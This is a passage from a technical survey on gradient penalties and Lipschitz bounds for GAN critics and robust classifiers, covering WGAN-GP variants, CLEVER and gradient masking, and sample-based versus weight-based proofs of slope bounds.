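which penalises only violations of the Lipschitz limit. They point out that the theorem covers lines between points that the cheapest plan matches up, while WGAN-GP pairs real and generated images at random. It also assumes a differentiable critic. If the generated samples lie at −1 and 1 and the real ones at 0, the best critic is 1 − |x|, which has a kink at 0. A smooth critic that comes close to this function has to level off near 0, and the two-sided penalty charges it for doing so.

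A simpler problem arises once the generated distribution matches the real one. Every critic then gives the two distributions the same average score, so a flat critic is as good as any other. The one-sided penalty is zero for a flat critic. The two-sided penalty is 10 with λ = 10, and it pushes the critic towards a slope of 1, which keeps moving the generated samples away from where they should be. This may partly explain why, in Petzka and colleagues' tests on two-dimensional data with λ = 5, the critic's loss oscillated around zero with the two-sided penalty but fell smoothly to zero with the one-sided one.

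On CIFAR-10 they compared the best inception scores during training:

| Penalty weight λ | Two-sided | One-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.78 | 8.02 |
| 5 | 7.82 | 7.86 |
| 10 | 7.84 | 7.99 |
| 100 | 7.55 | 7.82 |
| 200 | 7.47 | 7.72 |

The one-sided penalty seems the better default. It did better at every λ tested, although the difference at λ = 5 is smaller than the reported variation. At that value, slopes below 1 contributed almost nothing to the two-sided penalty, so it was already acting as a one-sided penalty. *On reproduction of On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) confirmed on toy data that the one-sided version is less sensitive to λ.

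### Averaging the penalty or taking the steepest point

Both versions average the penalty over the batch. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient and Unbiased Implementation of Lipschitz Continuity in GANs*, argue that only the steepest sampled point should count. Their argument starts from the fact that a penalty is a compromise. Suppose training could choose the critic's Lipschitz constant k directly. A constant of k lets the critic reach a difference of kW, so the best choice maximises

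kW − λ(k − 1)².

The maximum is at k = 1 + W/(2λ), where W is the Wasserstein distance. With λ = 10 and W = 20, k is 2. The one-sided penalty gives the same k, because k is above 1.

When k is 2, the averaged penalty pushes down a slope of 1.5 at a sampled point, even though the critic is steeper elsewhere. Zhou, Shen and colleagues found that these extra constraints distort the critic and the gradients it passes to the generator. They instead penalise the largest gradient in the batch, and found that they usually didn't need to keep steep points from earlier batches. When the limit must be exactly 1, they add a second term and adjust its weight until the largest sampled slope settles at 1.

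Taking the maximum fits the definition of a Lipschitz constant better, but only one gradient per batch then contributes to the penalty, and which one it is changes from batch to batch.

### Where to sample

Miyato and colleagues objected that a penalty at sampled inputs can't regularise the critic away from the data. Zhou, Shen and colleagues showed that it doesn't need to for estimating the Wasserstein distance. If the critic's slope is at most 1 at every point on the line between a real and a generated sample, their scores differ by at most the distance between the two samples. When this holds for all such pairs, the maximum difference between the mean real and mean generated scores equals the Wasserstein distance, regardless of how the critic behaves elsewhere.

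But the argument requires the limit to hold at every point of every line. With 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images, 2.5 billion lines connect a real image to a generated one, and each penalty term applies to one point on one of them.

The points between the samples matter. If the real samples lie on one side of a unit square and the generated ones on the opposite side, a critic that gives 1 to all the real samples and 0 to all the generated ones satisfies the Lipschitz inequality for every pair of samples. As Zhou, Liang and colleagues point out, those inequalities do not constrain the critic's values between the samples, so the generator may get no useful gradient. Petzka and colleagues also tried sampling near the real and generated images instead of on lines between them, but found no significant improvement.

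Another popular penalty, R1, applies only at real images and pushes the gradient towards 0 instead of 1. Li, You and Huang (2026) call it "a staple of stable GAN training" in *ROAD*, where they train fast text-to-image generators. Their critic returns many scores per image, and the usual approach applies R1 to the average score, which can miss steep slopes in individual scores. For example, if two scores have slopes 5 and −5, their average has slope 0, so the penalty is zero.

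Li and colleagues penalise the sum of the squared slopes of all the scores, which is 50 here. Computing each score's gradient separately would be slow, so they give each score a random sign, add the scores up and take the gradient of the sum. In the example, equal signs give a slope of 0 and opposite signs a slope of 10 or −10. The squares, 0 and 100, average to 50, so one gradient computation gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the penalty.

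### Penalising pairs of inputs

The Lipschitz condition applies to pairs of inputs, so one could also penalise pairs whose outputs differ too much for the distance between them. Petzka and colleagues tried this with random real and generated samples. It worked on toy data, but training on CIFAR-10 was very unstable.

Random pairs of inputs rarely reveal a steep slope, because the direction between them is usually nearly perpendicular to the gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries. If the critic's gradient has length 10, the slope in a random direction is typically about 10/√3072 ≈ 0.18, well below the limit of 1.

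Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, makes the pairs useful by choosing the second input adversarially. The method starts from an image x and a random direction, and computes how to turn that direction so that the critic's output changes more. One such step is usually enough. It then moves a random distance in the new direction, which gives a displacement r, and adds the penalty

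λ · max(0, |D(x) − D(x + r)| / ‖r‖ − 1)².

For a critic with a single output, one step finds the direction of the gradient near x, up to sign, so if r is short, the penalty is almost the same as the one-sided gradient penalty at x. With a longer r, the penalty measures the average slope over a larger distance. Terjék reports better scores on CIFAR-10 than comparable methods and recommends this penalty for networks with batch normalisation. It takes about as long as a gradient penalty, much longer than spectral normalisation, and has more settings to tune.

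### Dividing by the gradient instead

Wu, Shuai and colleagues, in *Gradient Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, wanted a limit that doesn't depend on which inputs training happens to sample. They replace the discriminator's output f(x) with

g(x) = f(x) / (‖∇f(x)‖ + |f(x)|).

The division uses the gradient at x itself, so it applies wherever g is evaluated. In a ReLU network, ∇f is constant within each region where the same units are on, so the slope of g there is (‖∇f‖ / (‖∇f‖ + |f|))², which is at most 1. Adding |f| to the denominator keeps the output between −1 and 1, even where f is nearly flat.

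Wu and colleagues' conclusion that g is 1-Lipschitz doesn't follow, because g can jump from one region to the next. Take f(x) = 1 + ReLU(x). Just to the left of zero, f is 1 and its slope is 0, so g is 1. Just to the right, f is still about 1 but its slope is 1, so g is about 1/2. Inputs on either side of zero can be arbitrarily close while their outputs differ by about 1/2, so g has no finite Lipschitz constant. With smooth activations, g doesn't jump like this, but its slope then also depends on how fast ∇f changes, which the formula doesn't limit.

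Gradient normalisation produced better images than both gradient penalties and spectral normalisation in Wu and colleagues' experiments. It is best seen as a way to stabilise training, not to guarantee a global Lipschitz bound.

### Gradient penalties for classifiers

Penalties on input gradients are older than GANs. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed one in 1992 under the name double backpropagation, and *DREG* (2026) traces the line from there and from contractive autoencoders to current Jacobian penalties. The usual form adds the squared norm of the Jacobian J, the matrix of slopes of all the class scores, at each training image:

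loss(x) + λ‖J(x)‖².

With the Frobenius norm, ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared slopes, which can be estimated with little compute using random signs, as in ROAD. Training a network to keep its output steady under random noise has a similar effect to penalising ‖J‖², because noise with standard deviation s in every entry produces an average squared change in the output of about s²‖J‖². This training only tests the network near the training inputs, so *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) goes too far in describing it as ultimately a penalty on the Lipschitz constant.

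One can instead penalise the gradient of the loss. If an attacker may change each pixel by up to ε, the loss rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues add this estimate to the training loss:

0.8 · loss(x) + 1.2 · ε‖∇loss(x)‖₁,

with ε in the units of the normalised pixels. This approximates training on attacked images without having to construct them.

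A small loss gradient doesn't by itself make a classifier robust. With two classes and a margin of m, the slope of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to m is −1/(1 + e^m). Multiplying all the scores by 10 raises a margin of 1 to 10 and shrinks the loss gradient at that input by a factor of about 590. The adversarial examples stay the same, as they do under any rescaling of the scores. Simple attacks follow the loss gradient and can get stuck where it is this small.

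*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes that many early defences looked robust only because of such gradient masking. Researchers now usually test with AutoAttack, a set of attacks, some of which don't use gradients. Even on an ordinary network, AutoAttack can succeed where a gradient attack fails. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attacked a standard ResNet-50 with ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises the loss. The network still classified 0.25% of the images correctly, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero. The loss gradient averaged 0.030 on the images where PGD failed, compared with 3,021 on the others.

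### Robustness under strong attacks

Earlier gradient penalties had not been competitive on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried theirs on ImageNet with a Swin transformer, an attention-based image classifier. They started from a pre-trained network, trained it for 100 epochs and compared it with adversarial training, which trains on attacked images (here made with three steps of PGD). The attacks could change each pixel by up to 1, 2 or 4 steps on the scale from 0 to 255:

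| Training | Clean images | AutoAttack, 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

Training with the penalty used only unaltered images, took 63% as long as adversarial training and reached 92% of its robust accuracy. Increasing the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered accuracy on clean images to about 76%. AutoAttack can find successful attacks but can't prove that no others exist, so the measured robust accuracies are upper limits on the true values.

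The penalty's results depended heavily on the activation function. With a ResNet-50 and a shorter training schedule, the penalty gave 30.0% accuracy under AutoAttack when the network used GELU, a smooth function similar to the ReLU, but only 6.8% with the ReLU. Switching from GELU to the ReLU also reduced accuracy on clean images from 60.3% to 16.9%. The activation hardly affected adversarial training, which reached 32.6% under AutoAttack with GELU and 31.6% with the ReLU.

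This is probably because the slope of a ReLU is either 0 or 1. A small change in the weights can switch a unit on or off and abruptly change the input gradient, but the second differentiation misses this change because the derivative of a constant is zero. This may explain why gradient penalties gave disappointing results in earlier work, much of which used ReLU networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also needed an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate to keep training from collapsing.

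Adversarial robustness depends on more than the size of the gradient. In another experiment, a network trained to concentrate the gradients of its class scores on the edges in the image, with no constraint on their size, reached 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 76.8% on clean images.

More recent work has looked for better norms to penalise and for ways to estimate them with less computation. Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, penalise the largest effect that any single input entry has on the class scores. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under a two-step PGD attack rose from 11.7% without a penalty to 13.3% with the Frobenius norm and 14.5% with their norm. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the figures were 20.2%, 20.7% and 23.4%. These gains are modest. They also provide little evidence about robustness to AutoAttack,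 because a two-step attack is weak.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) avoids input gradients by building its penalty from a simplified linear model of the network. With standard settings, this improved robustness but reduced test accuracy by 1–2%. The 2024 ImageNet comparison remains stronger evidence than any published result for either method because it combines a large dataset with AutoAttack.

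## What a sampled penalty leaves unbounded

A low gradient penalty doesn't put an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. Training can increase the penalty if that reduces the other terms in the loss by more. It also averages the penalty over many points and computes it only at sampled inputs.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues' formula gives the best critic a slope of 1 + W/(2λ), where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions and λ is the penalty weight. The slope therefore exceeds 1 for every finite λ as long as the distributions differ.

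Because the penalty is averaged over sampled points, steep slopes add little to the loss if they are rare enough. With λ = 10, a slope of 101 at one sampled point in a million adds 10 × 100² / 1,000,000 = 0.1 to the average loss. A slope of 10,001 at one point in ten billion adds the same amount. With 64 images per batch, a one-in-a-million point is sampled about once every 15,600 critic updates.

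WGAN-GP samples only on lines between real and generated images, so training never penalises the slope at an image off those lines. Even on the lines, samples near a real image can be rare. If a generated image is a distance of 30 from a real one, only about one in thirty samples on the line between them falls within a distance of 1 of the real image.

### What a penalty of zero would prove

If the one-sided penalty, which applies only to slopes above 1, were exactly zero, the trade and the averaging would no longer matter, because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if practically all of them are zero. How much this proves depends on whether the average is over the whole sampling distribution or a finite sample.

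If the penalty averages zero over the whole sampling distribution and the critic is smooth, the critic's slope is at most 1 at every point in the distribution's support. A slope above 1 at one such point would mean slopes above 1 in a small neighbourhood, which would be sampled with positive probability, so the average would be above zero. On any convex region within the support, the critic therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. With WGAN-GP's sampling, the support includes every line between a real and a generated image, so the critic's scores for a real and a generated image never differ by more than the distance between them. This need not hold for two real images, since the line between them may lie partly outside the support.

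An average penalty of zero over a finite sample proves only that the slope is at most 1 at those points. If n fresh random points are drawn after training and none has a slope above 1, then with 95% confidence, points with a slope above 1 make up at most about 3/n of the sampling distribution. For a million points, that limit is three in a million. The slope at any one of these steep points could still be arbitrarily large.

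### A function that passes at every sample

Let f be a function of one number with slope

1 + 50 · sin²(10πx),

and take samples at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The sine is zero at every sample, so the slope there is exactly 1, and both the one-sided and the two-sided penalty are zero. Halfway between samples the slope is 51.

Comparing outputs at neighbouring samples would detect this function, because f rises by 2.6 over each interval of 0.1, a ratio of 26. But the comparison would miss a function with slope 1 + 50 · sin(20πx), whose value at each sample equals x. Every pair of samples then has a ratio of 1 and every sample has a slope of 1, although the slope is again 51 a quarter of the way from each sample to the next. Ruling out such functions requires a limit on how fast the slope can change between samples.

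Both examples depend on the samples being regularly spaced. If the samples were random, about 91% of them would land where the first function has a slope above 2. For random samples to miss the steep part, it has to take up a small share of the input space. On a line, that makes it nearly harmless. If the slope is 51 over a stretch one millionth wide, the output rises by only about 0.00005 across it.

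In high dimensions a region can be wide and still have almost no volume. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries. In a ball with that many dimensions, a smaller ball with the same centre and 99% of the radius holds about 4 × 10^−14 of the volume. A network could be steep throughout that inner ball, and a million points drawn uniformly from the full ball would almost certainly miss it.

### What happens in trained critics

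Wei, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, were concerned about the critic's slope near real images, because early in training the generated images are far from the real ones and few of WGAN-GP's sampled points fall near the real data. They trained critics on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and tracked the largest gradient at the test images. Every 100 updates, they also drew 64 real images, split them into two groups of 32 and recorded the steepest slope between an image in one group and an image in the other. By both measures, a version with an extra term for real images kept to the limit of 1 better than WGAN-GP did.

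The extra term runs each real image through the critic twice, with different random units switched off by dropout, and penalises the difference between the two outputs. This difference isn't quite a slope, because nobody knows how large a change in the image each dropout pattern corresponds to. Dropout and the extra term together raised the inception score from 2.98 to 5.13, but dropout alone raised it to 4.29, which accounts for more than half of the gain. With all 50,000 images and a larger network, the term raised the score only from 7.86 to 8.12.

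*Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compares WGAN-GP with the paper's own method, which corrects the critic when the scores of any pair in the batch differ by more than the distance between them. The data were two-dimensional, so the critic's slope could be plotted everywhere, and each of the two distributions was a mixture of four Gaussians. After 2,000 updates with batches of 256, the new method's critic had a slope of 1 almost everywhere, while WGAN-GP's slopes were visibly wrong. With batches of 8, WGAN-GP did poorly even after 10,000 updates.

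On images, Kwon and colleagues found a deviation in the other direction. They drew 64 real and 64 generated images and computed the critic's steepest slope between a real and a generated one. For WGAN-GP it was below 1. This doesn't show that the critic was too flat, because random pairs rarely reveal a steep slope, and a critic with a gradient of length 2 can easily give a result below 1.

### Critics with a known right answer

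The most informative measurements come from *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, in which Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022) built pairs of distributions for which they knew a best critic exactly. They started from a function u, the minimum of one or more cones of slope 1, which is 1-Lipschitz. They then took a set of images and moved each one along a line on which u falls with slope 1. Moving an image by 5 lowers u by exactly 5, so the average of u falls by the average distance moved. The average of any 1-Lipschitz function can differ between the original and moved images by at most this distance. The average distance moved is therefore the Wasserstein distance, and u is a best critic.

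The images came from generators trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, with a little noise added. Korotin and colleagues trained critics with several methods, using λ = 10 for the gradient penalty, and compared the difference in average scores with the true distance. The table adds what Zhou, Shen and colleagues' formula predicts for the penalty, which is the distance times 1 + W/20:

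| Images | True distance | Formula for the penalty | Gradient penalty | Spectral normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 cone | 29.66 | 73.6 | 66.25 | 20.44 |
| CIFAR-10, 16 cones | 18.82 | 36.5 | 36.16 | 13.26 |
| CelebA, 1 cone | 58.24 | 227.8 | 212.07 | 178.77 |
| CelebA, 16 cones | 29.78 | 74.1 | 64.38 | 78.77 |

A critic with Lipschitz constant K can't give a difference of more than K times the true distance. Dividing the penalty's estimates by the true distances therefore shows that the critics' constants were at least 2.2, 1.9, 3.6 and 2.2, apart from a small sampling error. The one-sided penalty gave nearly the same estimates as the two-sided one. Weight clipping overestimated the distances by far more, with estimates well above 100 in all four cases.

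The formula's predictions for the gradient penalty are only 1% to 15% above the measured values. The formula has no term for rare or unsampled points, so the trade-off between the penalty and the rest of the loss seems to account for nearly all of the overshoot.

The gradients support this. Korotin and colleagues compare the critic's gradient at the samples with the correct gradient, reporting the mean squared error and the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions agree. If a is the root-mean-square length of the critic's gradient and c is the cosine, the error is a² − 2ac + 1, because the correct gradient has length 1. For the first row, an error of 1.79 and a cosine of 0.94 give a = 2.2. The other rows give 2.0, 3.7 and 2.3. So the slope was too steep even at the samples, where the penalised lines end.

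Spectral normalisation should have kept the slope at or below 1, but the same calculation gives 1.7 and 1.9 on CIFAR-10 and 7.8 and 5.7 on CelebA. This is probably because common implementations normalise a convolution's reshaped kernel instead of the full layer.

These are single runs on artificial pairs, and Korotin and colleagues did not train any GANs with them. But the results are good evidence that a standard gradient penalty can leave the critic two to four times as steep as the constraint allows.

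### The problem that the penalty solves instead

Milne and Nachman (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs with Gradient Penalty Compute Congested Transport*, worked out what the best possible critic computes under the one-sided penalty. In ordinary transport, moving a gram of sand by a metre costs the same whatever else is moving. In congested transport, the cost rises with the traffic along the way. Write i for the amount of traffic through a point and σ for the density of the penalty's sampled points there. With the weight λ as WGAN-GP defines it, the cost at that point is

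i + i² / (4λσ).

The first term alone would give the Wasserstein distance. The second penalises congestion, more heavily where sampling is sparse. Milne and Nachman compare σ to a local speed limit.

They proved that the largest value of the penalised objective equals the lowest total cost under this rule. It is strictly larger than the Wasserstein distance for every λ whenever the two distributions differ, and the excess shrinks at best in proportion to 1/λ. They also derived the slope of the best critic wherever there is traffic:

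slope = 1 + i / (2λσ).

With λ = 10, the slope is 2 where the traffic is 20 times the sampling density and 11 where it is 200 times. So the best critic exceeds the limit wherever mass moves, most severely where the penalty's samples are sparse relative to the traffic. If the ratio of traffic to sampling density is the same everywhere, it equals W, and the slope is again 1 + W/(2λ).

The theorem about the total cost requires both distributions to have bounded densities on a bounded convex region. The slope formula requires more, including a positive lower bound on one of the densities throughout the region, which is unrealistic for images. Both results also describe the best critic in a very broad class of functions. A real network may not be able to represent that critic, and WGAN-GP updates the generator long before its own critic reaches the optimum.

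### Why this may not matter for a GAN

A generator learns from the critic's gradient and never uses the estimated distance. If the critic is twice as steep everywhere as it should be, its gradients are twice as long but point in the same directions. Adam, the optimiser that WGAN-GP normally uses, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so this constant factor almost cancels out.

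The gradient penalty does get the directions of the critic's gradients right. On Korotin and colleagues' image pairs, the penalised critics' gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with the correct ones, compared with 0.35 to 0.42 for spectral normalisation and 0.25 to 0.48 for weight clipping. The penalty also kept its advantage on harder problems. In 128 dimensions, going from 4 cones to 256 reduced its cosine similarity from 0.92 to 0.56, while spectral normalisation's fell from 0.37 to 0.09.

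Korotin and colleagues suspect that spectral normalisation limits which functions the network can represent. This would be a drawback of constraining the weights, but not necessarily of having a global bound. Critics with orthogonal weights and sorting activations, which have a global bound of 1, did about as well as the gradient penalty on the same problems in up to 128 dimensions. Korotin and colleagues had no convolutional version of these critics to try on images.

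The Wasserstein distance also does not require a global limit. Kwon and colleagues proved, as Zhou, Shen and colleagues had argued, that the limit needs to hold only between pairs of one real and one generated sample. Limiting the slope at images that neither distribution contains uses up the network's capacity without improving the estimate of the distance.

Milne and Nachman suggest that congestion may help. Sending all the generated images to the same place would cause heavy congestion, so penalising congestion favours variety. The critic's gradient is also larger where more mass has to move faster, which might speed up training. They present both ideas as speculation, and no experiment in their paper supports either.

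Researchers still use gradient penalties alongside theory that assumes a strict Lipschitz limit. Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds relating their GAN's objective to the Wasserstein distance, assuming a 1-Lipschitz discriminator. They then trained the discriminator with a gradient penalty, which doesn't guarantee this, so the bounds don't strictly apply to it. The quality of the GAN's images doesn't depend on the bounds, however, and people usually discard the discriminator after training, so an undetected steep region can't do any harm then.

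### Estimating a classifier's local constant from samples

A classifier stays in use after training, and an attacker can look for its steep places. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, nevertheless proposed sampling as a way to measure robustness in networks too large for exact methods. Their score, CLEVER, estimates how far an image must move before the classifier can change its answer to a chosen target class. It works on the gap between the predicted class's score and the target's:

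1. Draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around the image.
2. Compute the length of the gap's gradient at each point, and keep the largest value in each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has an upper limit, to the 500 maxima.
4. Take that upper limit as the local Lipschitz constant, and divide the gap at the image by it. If the result is more than 5, report 5.

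The third step uses extreme value theory. As batches grow, the distribution of their suitably rescaled maxima can converge to one of only three families, and Weng and colleagues chose the one with a finite upper limit. The fitted limit lies above the largest slope in the sample, which corrects for the sampled maximum being too low. But unlike the sampled maximum, the fitted limit isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, nor is it guaranteed to be an upper bound.

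For nearly all images, a statistical test did not reject the fitted distribution. The test checks the fit over the range of the observed maxima, but the estimate extrapolates beyond that range. A steep region that none of the 512,000 points hit does not affect the maxima.

Another weakness of CLEVER is that it samples points too far from the image. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 entries at the usual size, and in that many dimensions almost all of the ball's volume lies within 0.1% of the radius from its surface. Nearly all of the sampled points are therefore about 5 away from the image. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest alteration that changes a classifier's answer, succeeded against three ImageNet classifiers at average distances of 0.19 to 0.84. CLEVER therefore measures slopes about six times as far from the image as a typical adversarial example, or more.

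If the CLEVER score were a valid certified radius, no attack could succeed at a shorter distance. Weng and colleagues checked this on 100 ImageNet photographs. For Inception-v3, the attack succeeded at a distance below the score on 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the target class. For ResNet-50 and MobileNet, the figure was at most 4%. Weng and colleagues regard the score as accurate for most images and note that it usually exceeded the attack distance by only a little. That is a fair defence of CLEVER as a rough measure of robustness, but the score can't serve as a guarantee, since every image where the attack succeeded below it is a counterexample.

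### The dispute over masked gradients

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that the overestimate can be arbitrarily large. An easily fooled classifier can be modified to round each input pixel to one of 256 levels before it enters the network. Ordinary 8-bit images pass through unchanged, so the classifier remains about as easy to fool. But the rounding function is flat except at its jumps, and a random point practically never lands on one, so every sampled gradient is zero and the network looks perfectly robust.

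A staircase has no finite Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER is meant only for functions that have one. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp. If the ramps take up a fraction δ of each step, their slope is 1/δ. Narrowing the ramps raises the true constant and makes it less likely that any sample lands on a ramp.

Such flat places can also arise by accident. A sigmoid unit with a large input has a slope so close to zero that the computer rounds it to zero. CLEVER produces only what Goodfellow calls "an estimate of a bound", not a bound, and it gives no warning when this rounding happens, so a user with a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the measurement failed.

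Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that they designed the score for people who can inspect the network. Someone who knows about the rounding can round the image first and then use the gradient of the rest of the network at the rounded image. They tested this on a 121-layer DenseNet with 100 ImageNet photographs, and masking no longer raised the score. For random target classes, the average score was 0.356 without masking, 0.262 with colours reduced to 3 bits per channel and 0.278 with JPEG compression.

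This deals with the staircase, though Goodfellow had already acknowledged that a user who knows about such a layer could remove it. The new score also estimates the Lipschitz constant of a different function, the network without the rounding. The network with the rounding has jumps, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant near them.

CLEVER avoids one accidental form of masking because it uses the class scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. But saturated units deeper in the network can still hide a steep slope, and the remedy for rounding works only if somebody knows which layer to bypass. Weng and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the concerns "can be safely eliminated".

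## Proving a bound over a stated region

There are two ways to prove an upper bound on a network's slope over a region. One is to sample the slope at points in the region, which gives a bound only if something limits how much the slope can change between them. The other is to work out from the weights which slopes the network can have inside the region. Sampling works only for inputs with a few entries. Working from the weights also handles images, but the bound can be far above the true Lipschitz constant.

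### From samples to every point

Suppose the gradient of f changes by at most β per unit of distance anywhere in a convex region, and every point of the region lies within r of a sample. If M is the largest gradient norm at any sample, then the gradient norm is at most M + βr everywhere in the region.

To prove this, let x be any point in the region and s its nearest sample. The gradient is β-Lipschitz and the two points are at most r apart, so the gradients at x and s differ by a vector of length at most βr. The gradient at s has length at most M, so the gradient at x has length at most M + βr. Since the region is convex, M + βr is also a Lipschitz bound there.

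This method accounts for the steep parts of the function with slope 1 + 50 · sin²(10πx), which sampling alone missed because the slope was 1 at every sample. The slope changes by at most 500π ≈ 1,571 per unit. With samples 0.1 apart, every point lies within 0.05 of a sample, so the slope is at most 1 + 1,571 × 0.05 ≈ 79.5. The true maximum is 51. Samples 0.01 apart lower the bound to 58.9.

The number of samples is the problem. To cover a cube with edges of length 1, one can divide it into small cubes and put a sample at the centre of each. In d dimensions, the corners of a small cube with side a are a√d/2 from its centre. For r = 0.1, the side can therefore be at most 0.2/√d, which takes 5√d samples along each edge, rounded up:

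| Input entries | Samples per edge | Samples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 4 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 12 | 18 | about 10^15 |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | 278 | about 10^7500 |

Checking the 12-dimensional grid at a million slopes per second would take more than 30 years. Arranging the samples more efficiently wouldn't make the method feasible for images. Balls of radius 0.1 around the samples must cover the cube, and in 3,072 dimensions each ball's volume is so small that at least 10^6500 are needed.

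Random samples can replace the grid in low dimensions. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), which tests models of an environment at sampled points, shows that if a region is split into K equal cells, N uniform draws miss at least one cell with probability at most K(1 − 1/K)^N. Hitting all 64 cells of the square with 99% probability takes 557 draws, and hitting all 10,000 cells in four dimensions takes about 138,000. A random sample can land in the corner of its cell instead of the centre, so r doubles to 0.2.

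### Where β comes from

The gradient's rate of change depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and β can be any upper bound on the Hessian's spectral norm. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derived such bounds from a network's weights. With one hidden layer and one output, the Hessian is

WᵀDW,

where W is the first weight matrix and D is diagonal. D has one entry per hidden unit, the unit's output weight times the second derivative of its activation function. Only D depends on the input. If the second derivative never exceeds h in size and no output weight exceeds w, then β = h · w · ‖W‖² is valid for every input.

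Suppose W has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the units are sigmoids with no offsets, and the output weights are 1. The sigmoid's second derivative is at most 0.0962 and ‖W‖² is 45, so β is 4.33. On the unit square, the largest slope at 64 grid samples is 2.03, which gives a bound of 2.03 + 0.43 = 2.46. This is looser than the product of the layer bounds, which is 2.37. With 6,400 samples, r is 0.01 and the bound falls to 2.19, compared with a true constant of 2.15.

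For deeper networks, Singla and Feizi's bound has one term per hidden layer. Each term contains the square of the product of the spectral norms up to that layer, so any slack in the product bound is squared too. In their tests on handwritten digits, the gap between the bound and the largest curvature they could find grew with depth. Penalising the bound during training raised the average certified distance for a four-layer sigmoid network from 0.005 to 1.05, while accuracy fell from 98.4% to 97.4%. Computing the curvature bound over a small region instead of over all inputs improved the results for two-layer networks, but a straightforward version for deeper networks helped little.

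*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) derives explicit bounds on the second and third derivatives of Lipschitz-constrained networks. Control engineers need such bounds when they check a stability condition on a grid of states.

ReLU networks have no finite β, apart from regions in which no unit switches. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, however short the step across it. Three ReLU units are enough to hide a spike between two samples:

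1,000 · (ReLU(x − a) − 2 · ReLU(x − a − w) + ReLU(x − a − 2w)).

This function is zero outside the interval from a to a + 2w and has slope 1,000 or −1,000 inside it. Since w can be arbitrarily small, no sample spacing is fine enough to guarantee that a sample falls inside the interval. For two-layer ReLU networks, Singla and Feizi instead looked for a quadratic function that provably stays below the gap between two class scores.

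β also has to be proved. Someone who estimates it from the gradients at the samples has only moved the original problem up one derivative. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* shows how easily a proof comes to rest on a measurement. This 2026 paper on heating and cooling control bounds the Lipschitz constant of its controller from the weights, which is a valid proof. It then estimates how strongly the building responds to commands from the largest ratio found in recorded data. That ratio is a lower bound on the true constant, so a guarantee that combines the two is only as good as the recordings.

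### What random draws show without β

Without β, fresh random draws can still bound how common steep points are. If each draw has probability p of a slope above a claimed limit L, then n draws all miss such points with probability (1 − p)^n. So if no draw exceeds L, p is below about 3/n at 95% confidence and about 4.6/n at 99%. With 10,000 draws, the 99% bound is about 0.046% under the distribution that produced the draws.

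The draws have to be fresh, not ones already used to choose the network. If someone tests 100 networks that each violate the limit at 0.046% of inputs, about one will pass by luck, so choosing the one that passed doesn't show that its violation rate is any lower. Even a network that meets the 0.046% figure could average up to 460 violations a day if it receives a million inputs a day. If the inputs come from a different source, which produces some of them up to ten times as often as the test distribution did, the probability of a violation could be as high as 0.46%.

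None of this limits an attacker, who searches for inputs that violate the bound instead of drawing them at random. If the attacker can reach such an input, they can use it every time, however improbable it was under the test distribution.

Random sampling can bound the slope across a whole region if β, a limit on how fast the slope changes, is known. If the slope at some point exceeds L + βρ, it exceeds L everywhere within distance ρ, where random draws may well land. In the unit square, at least a quarter of the disc of radius ρ around any point lies inside the square, even if the point is at a corner. For ρ = 0.024, that quarter covers 0.046% of the square, so 10,000 uniform draws that find no slope above L show, with 99% confidence, that the slope is nowhere above L + 0.024β. This protects against an attacker who stays inside the square. But the same test needs ρ = 0.20 in four dimensions,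 and in twelve it needs a ρ greater than 1, which is longer than the cube's edge.

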